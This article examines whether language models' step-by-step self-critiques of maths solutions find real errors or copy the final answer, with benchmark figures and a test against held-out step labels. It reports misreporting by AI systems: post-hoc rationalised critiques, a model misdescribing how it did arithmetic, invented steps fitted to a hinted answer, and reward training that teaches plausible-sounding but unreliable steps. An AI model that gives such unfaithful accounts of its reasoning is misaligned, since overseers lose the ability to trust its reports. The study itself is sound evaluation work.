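# Do a Model's Step-by-Step Self-Critiques Detect Errors or Follow the Final Answer?

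## What is a step-level self-critique, and what would make it faithful?

A large language model usually writes out its working before it answers a mathematics problem, and some models also grade that working. A step is one segment of the written solution, usually a paragraph. After each step, or at the end of the solution, these models add a short comment and a mark, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The comment and mark together are a step-level self-critique, and the mark for step t is the self-label, s_t. Developers want these marks because long solutions are tedious to check by hand. But a model can choose its marks by examining the steps or from its view of whether the final answer is right, and the marks may look the same either way.

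To tell whether a critique detects errors or follows the final answer, we need two values. The held-out step label, y_t, is an independent judgement of step t by a person or a stronger model, and the critic never saw it in training. The outcome, o, is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a model is asked for the sum of all real solutions of √(x + 6) = x. The correct answer is 3, but the model writes the four steps below and answers 1. Four different critics then mark the steps.

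| Step | Text of the step | y_t | Step checker | Outcome copier | Prospects critic | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Squaring both sides gives x + 6 = x². | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | So (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, with roots 3 and −2. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Both roots satisfy the original equation. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | The sum is 3 + (−2) = 1. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mistake is in step 3. At x = −2, the left side is √4 = 2 and the right side is −2, so only x = 3 is a solution. The step checker substitutes −2, finds that the two sides differ, and flags step 3. The outcome copier gives every step a 0 because the final answer is wrong, even though the squaring in step 1 is correct. Self-labels that follow this pattern show outcome agreement. The approver gives every step a 1, regardless of its content.

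The prospects critic estimates the chance that the solution, continued from the current point, will end in the right answer. Suppose we restart the model many times after step 1, and it reaches 3 in 70% of tries because it often notes at that stage that x cannot be negative. After step 2 lists −2 without noting this, the model reaches 3 in only 40% of tries. With a cut-off of 50%, step 2 gets a 0 although nothing in it is false. Conversely, a step that contains an error can get a 1 if the model usually repairs the error later.

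Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, call this chance the continuation value:

V_t = P(o = 1 | the problem and steps 1 to t)

They estimate V_t by sampling several continuations from step t and counting the share that end correctly. If a solution starts well but then makes a sign error it is unlikely to recover from, V_t is high before the error and near zero after it, so a prospects critic and a step checker would flag the same step. The two would disagree on recoverable errors and on valid steps that make a wrong final answer likely.

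Step 4's arithmetic is correct but relies on a false claim, so scoring it requires a convention. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem in *PROCESSBENCH*, a test set for finding errors in mathematical solutions, by asking only for the earliest wrong step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead judges the whole solution up to a given point, so once an error appears, the solution counts as wrong at every later point too. The table follows that rule, though a critic could reasonably give step 4 a 1. The rule suits short solutions better than long ones, where a model may go back and correct its own error.

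### Two senses of "faithful"

A self-label is valid if it matches the step's correct label (s_t = y_t). A critique is causally faithful if its stated reason produced the label. People use "faithful" for both, and either property can hold without the other.

The outcome copier might write beside step 3, "−2 fails, because √4 is 2." The label is valid and the reason is sound. But the copier took the label from the wrong final answer and would have given step 3 a 0 whatever it contained, as the 0 on step 1 shows. This is post-hoc rationalisation, a critique composed to justify a verdict that the model reached on other grounds. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) documents the same gap between stated reason and actual process in arithmetic. It traces how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59, with one pathway approximating the sum while another works out the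 last digit. Asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which gives the right answer but is not the method it had used.

In the reverse case, a critic might expand (x − 3)(x + 2), make a sign error, get x² + x − 6, and mark step 2 wrong because its product does not match. The label is incorrect even though the stated reason did produce it.

The causal sense is the older one in research on explaining language systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish a faithful explanation, which reflects the model's true reasoning process, from a plausible one, which people find convincing. They also argue that a model's wrong predictions should be explainable just as faithfully as its right ones. So neither human ratings of an explanation nor human-provided correct labels can test causal faithfulness. In self-critique,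 held-out step labels can establish that a critic's marks are valid, but not how the critic arrived at them.

Finding out where they came from requires an intervention, such as replacing step 3 with a correct step and leaving the final line at 1. The label should then change to 1 if the objection to −2 had produced the 0, but stay at 0 if the wrong answer had produced it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on models that judge summaries. It altered labels supplied to the judges alongside the material, examined how their explanations changed, and found that the judges frequently rationalised. This shows that the failure occurs, but not how common it is when a model marks its own mathematics, because these models were judging text supplied to them.

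Causal faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information about the process behind it, and they propose grading faithfulness by model, task and type of input. The Claude study supports this view. When the model computed the square root of 0.64, researchers found internal features for the intermediate step it described. When they gave it a hint about the answer to a harder problem, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that would lead to that answer. There is also no settled way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

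### What the critic has to go on

The outcome copier in the table was idealised because it had access to o, which showed that the answer was wrong. A model in use has no access to o, so its labels can only follow its own belief about the answer, where "belief" means only an estimate that can be read off its behaviour or internal state. If the model that answered 1 is confident in that answer, its copied labels are 1, 1, 1, 1, the same as the approver's.

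These beliefs are informative. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the internal activations of six reasoning models whether an intermediate answer was correct. For one 32-billion-parameter model on AIME competition problems, the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones more than 90% of the time. A critic that merely follows such a belief will often judge the final answer correctly, and some of the steps too.

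How much a self-critique can copy from the final answer depends on when the model writes it. An after-the-fact critique comes once the solution is complete. In *Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024), for instance, a model labels every step of its finished attempt, and nothing stops it from looking at the answer first. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) uses inline critiques, which the model writes straight after each step and before the next, so its mark on step 1 cannot copy an answer it has yet to write.

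It can follow confidence, though. Subhnil and colleagues prove that if a predictor is trained at every step on the eventual outcome, its best prediction is the expected continuation value given what it has seen so far. An outcome copier that has to write inline therefore becomes a prospects critic.

A model's confidence in an answer, which a self-critique might follow, forms early in some cases and later in others. Zhang and Chen's group used a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model to predict, before an intermediate answer appeared, whether it would be correct. On the MATH benchmark, the probe's accuracy was at most 79%. It was already within 14 points of that figure a tenth of the way through the passage leading up to the answer, and within 10 points halfway through. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) finds that reasoning typically passes a point where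 a shifting guess becomes a stable, high-confidence answer, often within a single step and well before the reasoning ends. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) finds much of this early commitment on easier material. The final choice is readable early on the multiple-choice test MMLU, while on tasks that need real computation the answer can emerge during the reasoning.

In all such readings, the decoded answer may be only the next word the model is about to output. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) probed a small model when it was about to name a wrong candidate. The probe recovered that candidate 96.6% of the time but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. In a different model on MMLU, the probe recovered the eventual answer more often than the candidate about to be named. None of these four studies asked the models for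 step marks, so they limit what an inline critic could be following but don't show what it does follow.

Placing critiques inline does less to keep them from following the answer as solutions get longer, because reasoning models often reach a candidate answer and then spend many more steps rechecking it. In a 48-step solution to a lottery problem that Xu and colleagues print, the model is already reconfirming its earlier result at step 33, so an inline critic could copy that result from about that point on.

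Their format also puts the written reason before the mark, but this order doesn't guarantee that the reason affects the mark. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to call a software tool. In some cases they could read the decision from internal activations before the model had produced any reasoning text. When they pushed those activations towards the other decision, the written reasoning often rationalised the switch. A model could likewise reach its verdict on a step before writing the justification, though deciding whether to call a tool is quite different from marking algebra.

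### How training enters

Many reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the text of successful solutions more likely and that of failed ones less likely. This signal is easy to compute, but it doesn't evaluate individual steps. Suppose step 3 above had rejected −2 "because the square root of a negative number is not real". The number under the root is 4, so the reason is false, but the answer would still be 3 and the bad step would earn the same reward as the good ones.

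A reward model is trained to supply such scores. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compares two kinds: an outcome reward model, which learns to predict whether a whole solution is correct, usually from its final answer, and a process reward model, which learns to predict whether each step is correct. For the process model, people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and training used the labels only up to the first mistake. The model's score for a solution was the product of its step probabilities. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing the best of 100 solutions by process score gave 72.9% correct answers, against 63.8% by outcome score. Both reward models graded solutions written by a separate model, so the results compare training signals and are no evidence about self-critique.

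Human step labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them instead. In one trial in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a model continued eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. Under that rule, the false claim in step 3 would pass if a single continuation happened to retest −2. The paper distinguishes a process reward model, which judges the present step, from a value model, which predicts eventual success, and argues that labeling steps this way mixes the second into the first. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature sometimes uses "process reward model" for the predictor of success too. A reported "step score" may therefore come from a step checker or a prospects critic, and readers can tell which only from how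 the labels were made.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a critic marks 1,000 steps, of which 200 are truly wrong.

| | Critic marks 0 | Critic marks 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step truly wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Step truly correct | 120 | 680 | 800 |

The detection rate is the share of truly wrong steps that the critic flags, here 120/200 = 60%. Some papers print it as "Err." The acceptance rate, or "Corr.", is the share of truly correct steps that the critic accepts, 680/800 = 85%, which leaves a false-alarm rate of 15%. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of detection and acceptance:

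2 × 0.60 × 0.85 / (0.60 + 0.85) ≈ 70.3%

Flag precision is the share of flagged steps that are truly wrong, 120/240 = 50%.

Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute because this critic and the approver both get 800 of the 1,000 steps right, even though the approver catches no errors. Balanced F1 gives the approver zero. Trained step scorers can come close to approving everything. When Zhang and Zheng's group trained one on an existing set of estimated labels, it accepted 95.0% of the error-free solutions in the hardest part of ProcessBench but located the first error in only 4.0% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 7.7%. Those figures are computed over whole solutions, and a faulty solution counts as correct only if the scorer finds the exact position of the first error, so they are not directly comparable to rates computed over separate steps.

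Flag precision shows how far to trust a flag, which balanced F1 does not, and it depends heavily on how common errors are. If the detection and acceptance rates stay the same but only 50 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, precision falls from 50% to about 17%. Precision can be modest even when errors are fairly common. On AIME problems, 48% of the flags raised by Xu and colleagues' self-critic (7,082 of 14,694) were right according to a stronger model's labels.

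### What people use step labels for

How useful each of the four critics is depends on the task. Locating a mistake requires something close to a step checker. Critic-CoT, for example, restarts a failed solution from the first flagged step, and an outcome copier would always send it back to step 1. Following the outcome is good enough for selecting among several finished answers. Critic-CoT also discards attempts with any flagged step before taking a majority vote, which raised accuracy on a 500-problem MATH test from 65.4% to 68.4% with 512 attempts per problem. A critic that was reasonably good at recognizing wrong answers could produce that gain without locating any errors.

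Step labels can also serve as rewards during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists dense feedback as a strength of process rewards, but warns that a scorer that favours plausible-looking steps may teach a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Labels copied from the outcome give every step of a solution the same mark, so they add no information about which step deserved the credit.

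Xu and colleagues caution that a positive mark does not guarantee correctness and that people reading solutions in tutoring or scientific computing may over-trust it. These readers usually see a mark with a fluent reason and have no held-out label to check it against. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

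## Why can copying the final answer look like error detection?

A model that checks each step and a model that just copies the final answer's verdict give a step the same mark whenever the step and the final answer are both right or both wrong. Their marks differ only when the step is right and the answer is wrong, or the reverse.

| Step | Final answer | Step checker | Outcome copier |
|---|---|---|---|
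| Correct | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 |

Many failed solutions start well, so correct steps in wrong-answer solutions are plentiful, but they are a weak test of error detection. A critic that only judges whether a solution is likely to succeed also accepts the early steps while success still looks likely. A critic that copies the final answer's correctness would accept them too if it tended to put its 0s (wrong-step labels) near the end. Wrong steps in right-answer solutions are a stronger test because a critic is less likely to flag them by accident when the final answer gives no reason to suspect an error.

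A model can reach a right answer after a wrong step in several ways. It may guess. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) attributes most of the flawed reasoning in *MathOlympiadEval*, its set of annotated solutions, to logical fallacies and guessing. The model may also repair its error later, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out. Or the error may not affect the quantity the question asks for.

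### How often right-answer solutions contain a wrong step

The labels in ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, show how common these cases are. The problems come from four test sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both up to Olympiad level). Twelve open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The solutions' paragraph breaks were inconsistent, so Zheng and colleagues used a language model to re-divide each solution into steps, then removed any whose final answer changed in the process. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions, half with right answers and half with wrong ones.

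Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics identified the earliest wrong step in each solution or labeled the solution error-free. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same verdict. If no three of the five agreed, the solution was discarded. Annotation removed about 30% of the benchmark's solutions, possibly including many on the hardest problems. Experts disagreed more often about solutions with errors. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the solutions eventually labeled error-free, but on only 47.8% of those eventually labeled as having an error.

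The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. All the models made more of these errors on harder problems.

Those models date from 2024. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by the newer GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions that reached the right answer, 24 (15.6%) contained a wrong step. Most of these errors were harmless. Eight were in exploratory work or were later corrected, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't change the result.

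Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. In one, the model had to say, among other things, whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is put on the bridge. It answered "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the frequency also falls.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger count, from a panel of language models that examined 1,920 attempts at the AIME 2026 competition by the open-weight model nemotron-3-super. The panel reported at least one defect in 505 of the 1,536 attempts with right answers (33%) and in 372 of the 384 with wrong answers (97%). No person checked these reports, and the panel saw the final answers, so its reports may partly follow them. The attempts also averaged about 150 steps, which gave the model many chances to make an error and then correct it.

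Current models still produce right answers with wrong steps, but not all of these solutions cleanly test whether a critic detects errors. When a solution corrects its own mistake, a critic that doesn't flag the mistake may have detected it but rated it unimportant. The instructions therefore have to count any false statement as an error, as Yeadon and colleagues' do.

### The score of a critic that reads only the answer

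Suppose the outcome copier judges whole solutions, reporting an error exactly when the final answer is wrong. On MATH, ProcessBench has 594 solutions with an error, 500 with wrong answers and 94 with right ones. The critic flags the 500 and misses the 94, so its detection rate, counted here over whole solutions, is 500/594 = 84.2%. All 406 error-free solutions have right answers, so it accepts every one of them. Its balanced F1 is

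2 × 0.842 × 1 / (0.842 + 1) ≈ 91.4%

The table repeats this for each subset. Zheng and colleagues published the counts but not this baseline; the last two columns are calculated here.

| Subset | Right-answer solutions | Of these, with an error | All solutions with an error | Copier's detection rate | Copier's balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 207 | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 594 | 84.2% | 91.4% |
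| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 661 | 75.6% | 86.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 759 | 65.9% | 79.4% |

A critic that copies the final answer catches none of the 521 errors in right-answer solutions, which make up almost a quarter of all the faulty solutions in the benchmark. Yet it would look like a strong error detector to a reader who saw only the last column. Balanced F1 reveals when a critic approves every solution, but not when it copies the final answer.

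Yeadon and colleagues ran the same baseline on their physics solutions, using a rule that compares only the final answer with the known one. Its balanced accuracy, the plain average of detection and acceptance rates, was 0.888, although it caught none of the 24 errors in solutions with right answers. All eight language models that read the full solutions without the known answer scored lower. They averaged 0.637, and the best of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 0.844.

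The eight critics then received the known answer, with a warning that a right answer does not imply sound reasoning. Their average balanced accuracy rose to 0.796. Error detection improved by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers, but did not improve on solutions that contained an error and still reached the right answer.

A model checking its own work can copy only its belief about the answer, so in practice it could not reach the scores in the table. Suppose a critic's belief is correct 80% of the time whatever the steps contain, close to the 79% that Zhang and Chen's probe reached on MATH problems. On ProcessBench's MATH subset, this critic would flag 400 of the 500 solutions with wrong answers. It would also flag about 19 of the 94 solutions with right answers but faulty steps, only because its belief about the answer was wrong. It would accept 80% of the error-free solutions.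 Its balanced F1 would be about 75%, which is respectable even though it never checks the steps.

### What changes when the critic must say where

These figures are not comparable to the ProcessBench scores reported in papers, which credit a critic on a faulty solution only if it finds the exact position of the first error. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 88.9% on MATH by that rule. The copier scored 91.4% on the much easier task of judging whether a solution contains any error, so its higher score does not mean it is the better critic.

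Copying the final answer fails at the harder task of locating the first error, because a wrong answer reveals almost nothing about which step went wrong. A model that only copies could still guess from position, since first errors tend to come early in a solution. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that guessing from position alone finds at most 19.3% of first errors on GSM8K, 18.9% on MATH and 22.5% on Omni-MATH. Two fairly small language models that read the steps found 52.0% and 48.5% on GSM8K and about a third on Omni-MATH.

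If the copier flags every wrong-answer solution and guesses the position of the first error at those rates, its first-error F1 is roughly 31% on GSM8K, 27% on MATH and 26% on Omni-MATH. This assumes first errors are equally easy to guess in right-answer and wrong-answer solutions. Several trained step scorers scored 26% or lower on Omni-MATH, so a low first-error score does not rule out copying.

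A high score rules out pure copying, but the critic could still be searching for errors only after deciding that the final answer is wrong. Such a critic does locate errors, but it doesn't look for them in solutions whose answers it accepts. If it searched perfectly, it would name the first error in every wrong-answer solution and none in right-answer solutions. Its first-error scores would then equal those in the last column of the table, from 98.3% down to 79.4%, and no critic of this kind could score higher.

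o1-mini exceeded that ceiling on the two hardest subsets, scoring 87.2% on OlympiadBench and 82.4% on Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, it correctly identified the first error in 568 of 759 faulty solutions (74.8%). At most 500 of those 568 solutions can have wrong final answers, so at least 68 had correct ones.

Mistaken doubts about the answer are unlikely to explain this result. The model wrongly flagged 8.3% of the error-free solutions. At that rate, mistaken doubts would produce only about 21 flags among the 259 solutions that had a right answer but a faulty step, and not all of those flags would be on the faulty step. So by late 2024, at least one prompted critic was checking steps to some extent when it judged other models' work. The bound is loose, and most critics' scores are too low to support the same argument. A proper test has to score right-answer and wrong-answer solutions separately.

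### How the benchmark's labels lean on the answer

ProcessBench's step labels are supposed to be independent of the outcome, but they are only partly so. The annotators first worked without the answers, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, which slowed them down and lowered the quality of the labels. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions and answers, but told them to check every step anyway.

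This could bias the labels in either direction. An expert who knows that the answer is right may read less suspiciously and miss errors, in which case 521 is an undercount. An expert comparing a solution with the reference may also object to a valid step because it belongs to an unfamiliar approach. Determining which effect is larger would require a second set of labels from people who had not seen the answers.

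The benchmark also leaves out solutions with a wrong answer but no error that the annotators could find. These were under 1% of cases, mostly on Olympiad-level problems. Dropping them is reasonable, because if the reference answer is right, a wrong answer must come from an error somewhere. But it also guarantees that the copier never raises a false alarm, so its acceptance rate is always 100%. Keeping them would have lowered the copier's score slightly.

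Reference answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically defective. They corrected the answers they used, but an uncorrected benchmark would mark some right answers as wrong. An annotator who trusts the official answer may then look for an error that does not exist.

Yeadon and colleagues' own labels share some of ProcessBench's weaknesses. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, two language models debated all 237, and the lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. When both sides named a wrong step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time. The lead author decided the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer but contained an error. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that whoever set the labels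 could see the reference answer, which may have made subtle errors in right-answer solutions easier to miss.

Automated labelling also misses errors in solutions that reach the correct answer. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, uses an arithmetic check and a language-model judge, which together find fewer than half of the flawed steps in these solutions. These labels would make a critic that copies the final answer look better than it is, because many of the errors it misses would never be counted.

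### How well current critics locate errors

The well-known ProcessBench scores for general language models are now out of date. In 2024, GPT-4o averaged 61.9% across the four subsets, the open-weight QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5% and o1-mini 87.9%. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) still compares its own trained scorer, which averages 75.8%, with these models. Wang and colleagues left the benchmark out of their 2026 tests because its solutions are much shorter than the reasoning they wanted to evaluate.

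Later step-labelled datasets include PRMBench, which starts from correct solutions and has a language model insert errors. This gives a label for every step, but Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) applies the method outside mathematics, to reasoning about sound recordings. It labels 23,497 steps, of which 41% are wrong.

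Hard2Verify is a harder successor to ProcessBench. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent Olympiad-level problems. Annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent over 500 hours judging all 1,860 steps and marked 780 wrong. They too had the official solutions. But 78.5% of the problems are open-ended, typically asking for a proof, so there is usually no short final answer for a critic to copy. The critic could still base its verdicts on a general impression that the proof fails.

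Pandit and colleagues asked each critic to mark every step, then used those marks to work out whether the critic had found any error and where it had placed the first one. In a separate run, they asked the critics for the first error directly. All scores below are balanced F1.

| Critic | Every step | Any error in the solution | First error, from the step marks | First error, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
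| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 75.7 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 62.8 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 64.8 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 38.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 7.3 | 2.5 |

On the same marks, GPT-5 scores 89.5 for detecting that a solution is faulty but only 75.7 for locating the first error. For Claude Sonnet 4, the drop is 35 points. A critic that recognizes a solution is wrong without finding the error would produce this gap, but so would a careful critic that finds a genuine error one step too late. Experts also struggle to locate the first error. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first one. We therefore can't infer from the gap how much a critic relied on its overall impression.

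The weakest critics have a different problem. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 58.0% on ProcessBench but scores 2.5 here because it accepts almost every step, much like the approver. It passes 98% of the correct steps and flags only 10% of the wrong ones.

Newer models have not clearly raised the top score. Wang and colleagues reran Pandit and colleagues' every-step task with GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5. With Wang and colleagues' own, more elaborate prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Opus 4.6 was correct in 81.7% of its flags but found only 62.5% of the wrong steps.

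These every-step scores are easier to achieve than they look, because Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. One early error can cause most of the later steps to be labeled 0. A critic that judges a solution likely to be wrong and flags its whole second half could label many of those steps correctly without identifying the error.

The most recent results on locating errors come from the physics solutions. Without the known answer, the eight critics correctly identified the first wrong step in an average of 26% of the faulty solutions. The average was 38% on 19 solutions where the physicists' choice, the result of the language-model debate and the final label were all the same step, so unclear labels explain only part of the difficulty.

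Almost all of this evidence comes from critics reading other models' finished solutions. In Hard2Verify and the physics study, a few critics also judged some of their own solutions, but the overall scores don't separate those from the rest. A model may be better or worse at finding errors in its own steps, but the same scoring problem applies. If its final answers and steps are usually right or wrong together, it will get most of the available points by following the final answer.

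## How can self-labels be tested against held-out step labels?

An evaluator can remove the advantage a critic gains from following the final answer by comparing steps only with other steps from solutions that had the same outcome. The within-outcome test has four stages:

1. Sample several solutions per problem from the model, along with its self-labels, and use the answer key to record each outcome, o.
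2. Obtain a held-out label, y_t, for each step from judges who see neither the self-labels nor the answer key.
3. Separate the steps of right-answer solutions from the steps of wrong-answer solutions.
4. Compare the critic's detection rate with its false-alarm rate inside each group.

Suppose each group has 1,000 steps, and the critic flags steps at random, 5% of them when the answer is right and 35% when it is wrong.

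| | Right-answer solutions | Wrong-answer solutions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong steps | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Wrong steps flagged (average) | 2.5 | 122.5 | 125 |
| Correct steps flagged (average) | 47.5 | 227.5 | 275 |
| Detection rate | 5% | 35% | 31% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 35% | 17% |

Within each group, the critic flags wrong and correct steps at the same rate, so it does not detect errors. In the pooled column, it flags wrong steps almost twice as often as correct ones only because 350 of the 400 wrong steps are in the group where it flags steps more often.

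The general condition uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another once a third is known:

I(s_t; y_t | o) = Σ P(s, y, o) log₂ [ P(s, y | o) / (P(s | o) P(y | o)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of s, y and o. It is zero exactly when the self-label and the held-out label are independent within both outcome groups. If a critic detects errors, the sum must be greater than zero. In the example, the pooled mutual information is about 0.013 bits and the conditional mutual information is 0.

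If the value is positive, the evaluator still has to check that the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate, because a critic that flagged correct steps more often than incorrect ones would also produce a positive value. Estimates from finite samples tend to be slightly above zero by chance. Shuffling the self-labels many times within each outcome group shows how large an estimate chance alone would produce.

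### Belief and position can still mislead

The model's belief about its answer can differ from the outcome, which can create a gap between the detection and false-alarm rates even within one group. Suppose the model doubts some of its right answers. The doubted solutions contain 200 steps, 30 of them wrong, and the trusted ones contain 800 steps, 20 of them wrong. A critic that flags 30% of steps at random in doubted solutions and 2% in trusted ones detects 19% of the errors with 7% false alarms. This gap arises because the doubted solutions have a higher share of wrong steps, even though the critic doesn't examine any step.

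Step position causes a similar problem. If errors cluster in certain parts of a solution and the critic tends to flag those parts, its labels will match the held-out labels better than chance.

A logistic regression can account for all of this at once. Let b be the model's own verdict on its answer, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, which the evaluator collects in a separate conversation before asking for step marks. For step t of a solution with T steps:

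log-odds(s_t = 0) = α + β(1 − y_t) + γ(1 − o) + δ(1 − b) + f(t/T)

Here f is a flexible curve for position. The coefficient β measures how much more readily the critic flags a wrong step than a correct one when the outcome, verdict and position are the same. In the first example, a regression without o gives an odds ratio (e^β) of about 2.2, and adding o lowers it to 1. Adding the term (1 − y_t)(1 − o) lets β differ between solutions with right and wrong final answers.

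A stricter version of the regression gives each solution its own intercept α, so steps are compared only with other steps of the same solution. Anything constant across a solution cancels out, including the outcome, the verdict on the answer and the difficulty of the problem. For an inline critic, confidence changes from step to step, so the regression must also include an estimate of the continuation value at each step.

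These controls can hide real detection. Detecting an error in step 3 may lower a model's confidence in its answer, and adjusting for that confidence then removes part of the effect of detection. A β that stays positive after the adjustment is good evidence of step checking, but one that falls to about zero is ambiguous, so evaluators should report β with and without b.

### Labels that do not lean on the answer or the self-labels

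A previous score can influence a judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested judges whose prompts included information from an earlier evaluation. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect on the model and task where it tried them. Hiding the self-labels from judges is therefore safer than asking judges to ignore them.

The answer key can also affect the labels through the judge's instructions. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), the judge is instructed to label the steps, compare the solution's answer with the reference, and re-check the labels if the answers differ. A judge that follows these instructions checks wrong-answer solutions twice and right-answer solutions once, so it is more likely to miss errors in right-answer solutions.

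Withholding the answer key does not fully blind a capable judge. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) designed an audit in which the auditor never sees the correct answer and checks only whether the steps support the conclusion. They first measured each model's accuracy on grade-school problems, then added a confident hint for a wrong answer and recorded the new solution. The auditor examined that solution, and the model revised it. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B derived 45 but answered 50 to match the hint, and the auditor pointed out the contradiction.

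The default auditor was GPT-4o, which solves 97.2% of these problems by itself, so it can usually tell whether an answer is right without the key. Hiding the solution's later steps helps to limit this, and one of the prompts that Yeadon and colleagues used shows the judge only the problem and the solution up to the step in question. A judge could still work out the answer from the problem. This is another reason to split by outcome, because a judge that is merely stricter whenever the answer is wrong does not create a gap within either group.

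Results also depend on which model is the judge. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used judges from three model families to look for illegitimate shortcuts in the same 300 solutions. The Gemini and Claude judges flagged 26.4% and 25.8%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. When Chang and Geng re-scored responses with GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o, the measured effect of critiques on Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed from a net gain of 30 correct answers to a net loss of 11.

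Repeated votes from one judge do little to fix this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repeated votes from the same Qwen3 judge had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent.

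Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are checking steps, because two judges who both follow the final answer will also agree, as Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) point out in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* People therefore need to label a sample of the steps. The judge should also come from a different model family than the critic, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots.

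### Why only the first error has a clear label

The label of a step that follows an error depends on a convention, as step 4 of the equation example showed, so Zheng and colleagues mark only the earliest error. Pandit and colleagues count every step that builds on an error as wrong, whereas *OPV* (2025), a system for verifying long solutions, accepts mistakes that the solution later corrects.

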